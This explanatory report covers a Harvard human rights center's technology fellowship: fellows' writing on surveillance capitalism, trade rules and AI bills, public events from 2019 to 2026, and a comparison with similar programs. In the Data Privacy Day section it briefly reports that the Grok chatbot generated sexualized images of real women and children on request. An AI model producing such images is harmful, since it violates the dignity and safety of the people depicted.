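1. Resist the frantic pace of technology development.
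2. Create data by communicating with people instead of extracting it from them.
3. Acknowledge that what people say can be ambiguous.
4. Design platforms that let people criticize from the bottom up.
5. Accept both the burden and the privilege of creating and interpreting data.
6. Create data in a way that nurtures the communities and places it comes from.

The authors draw on projects such as a platform for witnessing racism and a public health initiative in Eastern Africa that gathered data from citizens. Their center had worked on these issues for a decade and founded three start-ups, according to the Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *Technology & Human Rights Fellowships for CGHR Team*. The fellowship mainly gave them a chance to turn that experience into general advice. They based the advice on their own projects and did not compare them with faster ones, and the first recommendation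 will not suit every case. A famine warning, for example, is useless if it arrives late. Slowness makes more sense for a biometric database, where a mistake can endanger people for the rest of their lives.

### Notes from the New Frontier of Power

In early 2025, the 2024–25 fellows began publishing short commentaries under this title. Zuboff introduced the series with her fusion scenario. Patrick Lin wrote about domestic surveillance under the Trump administration, and Nai Lee Kalema wrote about governments that depend on Silicon Valley for their daily operations. Burcu Kilic and Sebastian Smart examined obstacles to regulation outside the United States.

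In *American Workers vs. Surveillance Capitalism*, Kilic (2025) argues that the US government has used trade agreements to protect technology companies from foreign regulation. Under President Obama, the companies obtained a binding chapter on electronic commerce in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal among twelve countries. Trump abandoned the deal in 2017, but the remaining members kept most of the American provisions, and Trump's agreement with Mexico and Canada adopted its digital rules. That agreement generally prevents governments from requiring a company to hand over source code in order to sell software in their country.

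In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew some of its proposals for similar rules from World Trade Organization talks among 90 countries. Kilic expected Trump to return to the earlier policy and argued that this would hurt the American workers Trump claimed to represent. Employers increasingly use algorithms to monitor staff and set wages, and the trade rules would give governments less freedom to intervene.

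Kilic identifies a real obstacle to Zuboff's plan. A legislature that wants to ban the extraction of behavioral data may find that its government has already signed away part of the power to do so. But Kilic does not name a law that these rules have blocked, and the argument would be much stronger with one. *The Geopolitics of Surveillance Capitalism*, a longer paper by Kilic, extends the argument to development banks and standards organizations, which Kilic says make data extraction seem like a normal part of modernization.

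Smart, a human rights lawyer who had worked for Chile's national human rights institution, was responding to remarks Mark Zuckerberg made on January 7, 2025. Zuckerberg promised that Meta would work with Trump against governments "going after American companies", and accused Latin American countries of running "secret courts" to remove content. Smart defended the region's record. Brazil's Supreme Court had banned X for 40 days in 2024 after the company refused to appoint a legal representative in the country, and Chile had written protection for brain data into its constitution. Smart described Latin America as an emerging leader in regulating AI.

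In *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, Smart (2025) searched the databases of four national legislatures for measures on artificial intelligence, mostly up to January 2025. Smart found 14 in Argentina, 14 in Brazil, 8 in Chile and 17 in Peru, nearly all of them bills that had not become law. For each measure, Smart recorded details such as whether people would have a right to know when an AI system was in use and whether they could contest its decisions.

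Few of the bills offered rights that anyone could enforce. Many only added criminal penalties for misusing AI. Others borrowed language from the European Union's AI Act or from UNESCO without creating an institution to apply it. One Peruvian bill would have spread AI video surveillance across the country, and another would have required every public body to use AI. Smart also found more promising measures, including a Chilean government bill with enforceable duties to explain automated decisions, and a Brazilian law of April 2025 that raised the penalty for psychological violence against women when the abuser uses AI.

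Smart analyzed bills as legislators introduced them, so later amendments may have improved some. The search term also misses bills that regulate algorithms without using the words "artificial intelligence". Even so, the count undermines the commentary's claim that the region leads in regulating AI. The count doesn't affect the example of X, where a court enforced a simple legal requirement against a powerful company.

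In the paper, Smart describes Peru's record as "quantity without depth", a phrase from work with Montori, the diabetes specialist in the same cohort. A lawyer and a physician would probably not have worked together on Peruvian AI bills without the fellowship. Their collaboration is better evidence of the fellowship's influence than a former fellow's later career.

### Data protection in 2025–26

Olivier Alais joined the next cohort from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that develops technical standards for communications. In a commentary for the center, Alais starts from the right to privacy in article 12 of the Universal Declaration. Alais points out that nobody may enter a neighbor's home and search the drawers, yet companies and governments routinely do something similar with personal data. Alais also compares platforms that encourage compulsive use to the tobacco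 industry, which governments eventually regulated.

The comparison with a burglary works for a person's own messages or medical file, but less well for the collective data that worries Risse, because a company can use that data without searching the person's own records.

Besides legislation, Alais wants governments to build their own digital services and standards organizations to design technology that respects rights from the start, though Alais grants that standards offer no guarantee. Public services would make people less dependent on companies, but they would also give the state more data directly. As a safeguard, Alais would anchor these services in democratic values. But in Zuboff's fusion scenario, the government has already stopped respecting those values, so the designers would also need to limit how much data the services collect.

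## Public events and comparison with similar university programs

The center has held public events on technology throughout the program. For several years it ran a talk series called Towards Life 3.0. Since 2024 it has organized larger events on surveillance capitalism. Zuboff has argued at these events for abolishing surveillance capitalism, while other speakers would rather enforce rules, audit algorithms or build new public institutions.

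### Towards Life 3.0

Risse started the series in spring 2019 and borrowed its name from *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In Tegmark's scheme, bacteria are Life 1.0 because evolution determines their bodies and their behavior. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn new behavior but can't do much to redesign their bodies. Life 3.0 could redesign both its body and its behavior, and AI might lead to it. Risse invited scholars, technology leaders and public interest technologists to discuss the long-term effects of AI on society and human life.

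The Carr Center planned to hold sessions on selected Monday evenings at the Kennedy School, with a light dinner for attendees and a broadcast on Facebook Live, according to the calendar listing *Towards Life 3.0* (2019). The listing was for a talk by James Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist, scheduled for April 22, 2019.

Many of the subjects were less futuristic than the title. *Towards Life 3.0* (2020) lists Joan Donovan, who led a research project on technology and social change at the Shorenstein Center, as the January 2020 speaker, with disinformation in US elections as her topic. The Carr Center scheduled Brittan Heller, one of its technology fellows, to discuss human rights in virtual and augmented reality on March 9 (*Reimagining Reality*, 2020). The next day, Harvard announced that it was moving its classes online because of the pandemic.

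The series moved online too, and the center still held virtual sessions in 2022 and 2023, after the campus reopened. In a March 2021 session, Risse and Zuboff (2021) discussed surveillance capitalism and democracy, three years before they began running the fellowship together.

Another fellow, Elizabeth Renieris, spoke about "reclaiming human rights at the dawn of the metaverse" at a virtual session on December 1, 2022, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Beyond Data* (2022). The metaverse was the industry's name for the immersive virtual worlds it was then promoting. Renieris's book of the same title came out two months later. She argues that laws focused on data can't adequately protect people, and that lawmakers should start from human rights instead. A company could follow every rule on consent and data security and still build a virtual world that manipulates its users.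 Data rules are easier to enforce, though, because a regulator can inspect what a company stores more readily than it can establish harm to someone's dignity or autonomy.

In his April 2023 session, Steven Feldstein, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, spoke mainly about governments. He said that political leaders increasingly use digital surveillance and censorship, which carry less risk of public backlash than traditional methods and tend to cost less over time. Schauble and Song, in *HKS Carr Center Hosts Panel on Future of Technology, Policy, and Human Rights*, also report his example from the war in Ukraine, where Russia attacked a television tower because cutting Ukrainians off from information would help its forces take control quickly.

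Feldstein thought people were too quick to look for technical fixes and suggested arms control as a better model. Governments could penalize firms that develop spyware, which would reduce the supply of the most sophisticated tools. The United States had already restricted exports to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, in 2021.

Arms control works best when only a few suppliers can make a weapon. That is roughly true of the most advanced spyware. But Feldstein also warned that private innovation was giving more countries access to military technology, and that Turkey and Russia were close to developing "fully autonomous killer drones". Penalties on a few firms would do little about drones that many countries can build from commercial parts. Zuboff's ban would not solve Feldstein's problem either, because spyware companies earn their money by selling to governments and could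 survive the end of surveillance capitalism.

The Carr-Ryan Center now describes Towards Life 3.0 in the past tense, so the series has probably ended.

### The forum of September 2024

The center opened its work on the new theme with a forum at the Kennedy School on September 20, 2024, which it says it co-hosted with the School's Institute of Politics. The speakers were Zuboff; Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021; Beeban Kidron, a member of Britain's House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights online; and Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's outgoing competition commissioner. Helena Malikova, one of that year's fellows, worked in the department that Vestager oversaw.

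Vestager was the most optimistic. She said it was "not too late" to stop the exploitation of personal data and described what the European Union had already done, according to Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism*. Under the Digital Services Act, democracies can decide what is illegal online, as they do offline. The Digital Markets Act prevents the largest platforms from using their position to gain an unfair advantage over businesses that depend on them. The AI Act, which was not yet fully in force, addresses discrimination when AI affects important decisions about people.

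Vestager summed up European privacy law as "You own your data." The law gives people rights over their data, such as the right to see it and sometimes to have it erased, but doesn't make it their property. Risse, who introduced the speakers, prefers collective ownership.

Kidron wanted lawmakers to be bolder. She said that passing one law on targeted advertising and another on child sexual abuse risks creating a "hierarchy of harm" while the system behind these problems keeps spreading. She wanted lawmakers to imagine the world they would like to live in and work out how technology could help. In *Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center Holds Inaugural Event for ‘Surveillance Capitalism’ Initiative*, Church and Feng quote her as saying that governments would then have to apply the rules "routinely and ruthlessly".

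Ressa was less hopeful than Vestager and said it was "almost too late". She wanted laws to end "surveillance for profit" and prevent algorithms from discriminating. She also thought democracies needed new systems of governance and civic engagement, because technology had overturned the old power structures and put journalism at risk.

Zuboff said it was too late for regulation to be effective. In her view, a regulator only asks a company to behave a little differently, and nobody should make that kind of compromise with something "categorically immoral".

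Kidron and Zuboff therefore agreed about the problem, since both thought separate laws for separate harms left the cause untouched. They would also agree on much of the solution if Kidron's rules included a ban on extraction. Vestager was further from Zuboff, because the Digital Markets Act is supposed to give people more choice between companies, and Zuboff thinks competing companies could all extract the same data. Vestager had the advantage of being able to describe laws that already existed, whereas no legislature had tried to abolish surveillance capitalism.

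Zuboff also explained why the United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration wanted the private sector to lead the development of the internet, but some people in Washington objected and began to outline privacy legislation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, intelligence agencies wanted as much information as possible, and companies could supply data that the Constitution barred the agencies from collecting themselves.

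This account is plausible for 2001, but Congress had more than two decades after the attacks to return to the subject. Disputes about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws better explain its more recent failures.

A student said Europe no longer seemed to have any big AI companies and asked whether European legislation was stifling AI. Vestager replied that Europeans would make "very poor Chinese" and "not good Americans", and should stay true to a model built on free education and inclusive healthcare. Zuboff called "innovation" a "dog whistle" for not passing laws, and said real innovation would begin when a few companies no longer controlled the whole AI market. Neither said whether the laws had slowed European companies.

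### The panel of October 2025

On October 16, 2025, while the fellows were in Cambridge for their fall meeting, the center held a panel on defending democracy against what the Carr-Ryan Center's *Surveillance Capitalism, Power, and our Democratic Future* (2025) calls "a corrupt information space". Zuboff spoke by video, and Alondra Nelson and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil joined Risse on stage. O'Neil left finance around the time of the Occupy Wall Street protests and wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about harmful algorithms.

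Risse began with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Yoder, he said the plan had replaced earlier talk of safety and ethics with "AI opportunity", and that people should not mistake this for deregulation. He said the government was aligning itself more closely with the largest technology companies, promoting data centers that run on fossil fuels, and exporting American AI, and that human rights had disappeared from the agenda.

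Nelson proposed regional "public AI labs" that would develop technology without extracting people's data, a national registry of high-risk AI systems, and a "democratic innovation index" to measure whether technologies strengthen or weaken civic life. She also proposed stronger privacy protections for workers whose managers use automated systems. She argued that society does not have to choose between rights and innovation, and pointed out that labor and environmental reforms had created new industries.

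O'Neil wanted people to measure what algorithms do instead of trusting them. "You wouldn't fly a plane without a cockpit," she said, and argued that audits of algorithms should be as routine as safety checks in aviation. She expected the public to demand reform once auditors could show who was getting hurt. But she warned that some algorithms could treat every group fairly and still be terrible for everyone, "because they might be destroying democracy".

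That warning points to a limit of audits. An auditor can count rejections to find out whether a hiring algorithm rejects too many women, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a platform's algorithm has damaged democracy. Nelson's index is an attempt to provide such a measure, though she would have to specify what it counts.

Zuboff repeated her call for abolition. She noted that delegates at a 1948 United Nations conference in Geneva had already debated how to prevent propaganda and false reports from threatening peace. She argued that every major American framework for the internet since a 1997 Clinton administration policy paper had let the private sector lead, which she called "democratic self-evisceration".

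The three proposals could either support or undermine one another. A company that passes an audit can claim that its business is legitimate, which would make abolition harder. But legislators are more likely to ban a practice after auditors have shown that it does harm. Nelson's public labs would be useful with or without a ban, and after a ban they could help replace services that had relied on people's data. Routine audits could begin soonest, because governments and companies could start with particular uses such as hiring and credit. A ban would need far more political support than Zuboff's side has in Washington, as Risse described it.

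### Geneva and Data Privacy Day, 2026

On January 13, 2026, the center held a roundtable in Geneva with the B-Tech Project, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies. Participants from governments, universities and advocacy groups discussed whether the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights could still guide such companies. Yoder and Gates report broad agreement that the world the Principles were meant for no longer exists.

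When an AI system wrongly denies someone a benefit, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. The fault could lie with the designer, the supplier of the data or the agency that used the system, so the victim may not know whom to sue. Participants considered regulation, lawsuits, public procurement and pressure from investors, but many doubted that regulators could keep up with the technology or that courts could handle harm on such a scale. They saw more opportunity in the identity and payment systems that governments and development banks are now funding, because designers can still build in protections before these systems do harm. They also discussed the energy and water that data centers use.

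Some participants were interested in new rights to mental integrity and to live without certain technologies, but thought these ideas needed careful debate before becoming law. They were more cautious than Risse, who announced a fourth generation of rights. The roundtable also followed the program's older approach of working with business. The Guiding Principles are based on the assumption that a company can respect human rights and stay in business, which Zuboff denies for companies that depend on behavioral data.

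Later that month the Carr-Ryan Center published commentaries by Zuboff and 13 current and past fellows for Data Privacy Day. In the collection, *Data Privacy Day*, Payas Parab writes that more than 155,000 Californians had signed up by January 20 for a free state tool that asks registered data brokers to delete their information. California had about 545 such brokers. The tool makes deletion much easier, but people still have to ask for it after companies have collected the data, so the tool falls well short of what Zuboff wants.

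Odanga Madung proposed a "right not to be generated" in response to a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, which had produced sexualized images of real women and children at users' request. Lisa LeVasseur reported that nearly 48,000 apps shared data with TikTok through software TikTok supplies to developers. She and Patrick Lin argued that the sale of TikTok's American operations to a mostly American group of investors had made the privacy risks worse.

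Zuboff wrote that 88.8 percent of respondents in a survey of more than 5,000 people aged 16 to 24 in five countries had ranked privacy as the most important of ten rights. That level of agreement would be extraordinary if each person had to choose one right. More likely, respondents rated each right separately and privacy got the highest score.

### Five similar programs

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center studies the internet and society, and introduced its latest fellows in *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026*. The Kennedy School's Belfer Center housed the Technology and Public Purpose (TAPP) Project and described the project's second cohort in *Announcing 2021-2022 Class of TAPP Fellows*. At the University of California, the CITRIS Policy Lab ran a fellowship with the advocacy group Taraaz and named the participants in *Announcing the 2021 Technology and Human Rights Fellows*.

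Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator brought governments, companies and advocates together at conferences. The incubator's *Human-Centered AI* (2019) covers one of them. The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex, in England, was a research project led by the law professor Lorna McGregor. Neither of these other two programs was primarily a fellowship.

| Program | Guiding framework | Who takes part | Pay and residence | Main outputs | Status in 2026 |
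|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carr-Ryan Center's Technology and Human Rights Program | Universal Declaration and, since 2024, Zuboff's and Risse's work on surveillance capitalism and epistemic rights | 15 fellows (2026–27); earlier cohorts included academics, lawyers, journalists and advocates | Unpaid, with travel subsidies; mostly online, with one campus visit a semester | Papers, commentaries and public events | Active |
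| Berkman Klein Center | AI that promotes "human agency, dignity, and genuine connection" (2026) | Technologists, lawyers, scholars and other practitioners (2026) | Spring appointments from March 9 to August 31, 2026; announcement gives no pay | Research, open-source tools, workshops and public writing (2026) | Active |
| Technology and Public Purpose Project | Technology that serves the public good (2021–22) | Practitioners from the public and private sectors (2021–22) | Ten months in residence (2021–22); announcement gives no pay | Policy analysis and practical proposals (2021–22) | Unconfirmed |
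| CITRIS Policy Lab and Taraaz fellowship | Human rights, including the UN Guiding Principles (2021) | Two University of California graduate students (2021) | Virtual final event (2021); announcement gives no pay or residence rule | A toolkit for city officials and an AI policy proposal for Nigeria (both planned in 2021) | Unconfirmed |
| Global Digital Policy Incubator | Human rights and new forms of governance (2019) | Officials, company staff, academics and advocates (2019) | One-day conference, on campus and online (2019) | Annual conference (2019) | Unconfirmed |
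| Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project | International human rights law (2019) | University researchers (2019) | Research project at the university, not a visiting fellowship (2019) | Research reports and articles (2019) | Unconfirmed |

The programs differ most in how they deal with technology companies. Six speakers at Stanford's 2019 conference worked for Microsoft, Facebook, Google or Salesforce. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, opened the day in conversation with Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. No company representatives spoke at the Carr Center's 2024 forum or on its 2025 panel. Their absence made it easier for speakers to ask whether a business like Facebook's should exist. But nobody on stage had a reason to defend the companies, so claims such as Zuboff's about the decline of democracy met less resistance than they would have at Stanford.

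The Berkman Klein Center has a broader agenda. Among its spring 2026 fellows, Kerrick Staley is studying how to control advanced AI agents that behave maliciously, and David Zvi Kalman is developing Jewish responses to AI. Rebecca MacKinnon, who previously led global policy advocacy at the Wikimedia Foundation, is writing about freedom and democracy in the age of AI. MacKinnon's project would fit the Carr-Ryan fellowship's current theme well, but Staley's would not. The Carr Center's 2018 agenda could have included both, so the narrower theme has at least reduced the overlap between the two Harvard centers.

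The Belfer Center's Technology and Public Purpose Project required much more of its fellows' time. They spent ten months at Harvard in 2021–22, while technology fellows at the Carr-Ryan Center can keep a job in another country. The Belfer fellows also worked toward the public good rather than human rights specifically. A city could argue that cameras on every street serve the public good because they reduce crime. Someone who starts from human rights would first ask how the cameras affect the people they record, even if most residents approve.

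At the University of California, the two fellows in 2021 each planned to write a document for particular officials. Brie McLemore planned a guide to the privacy risks of "smart" streetlights, based partly on interviews in Oakland, where a city commission oversees police surveillance technology. Ifejesu Ogunleye planned to assess what AI could contribute to Nigeria's economic goals. Both projects are closer to the practical work the Carr Center invited in its first call for fellows than to the theoretical work it now favors.

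In a 2019 report, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of Essex studied live facial recognition while the London police were testing it. The technology compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, and the researchers could confirm that only 8 of its 42 matches were correct. Smart's count of Latin American AI bills is also empirical, but it is based on legal texts, so Smart could not observe how a system treats people.

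The program's closest personal ties are within Harvard. The Berkman Klein Center helped organize the 2018 conference, and Mhlambi held fellowships at both centers. In April 2024 Zuboff lectured on AI and surveillance capitalism, with Risse and the Berkman Klein fellow Bruce Schneier on the panel, according to the Harvard STS Program's poster, *Fool Me Twice* (2024). Sarah Hubbard, a Belfer Center fellow, moderated Feldstein's session with Risse. As a senior fellow of the Ash Center, another Kennedy School institute, she also moderated a Towards Life 3.0 session with the political scientist Henry Farrell (Ash Center, *Towards Life 3.0 with Henry Farrell*). Outside Harvard, McGregor traveled from Essex to moderate the panel on privacy, free expression and democracy at Stanford's 2019 conference.
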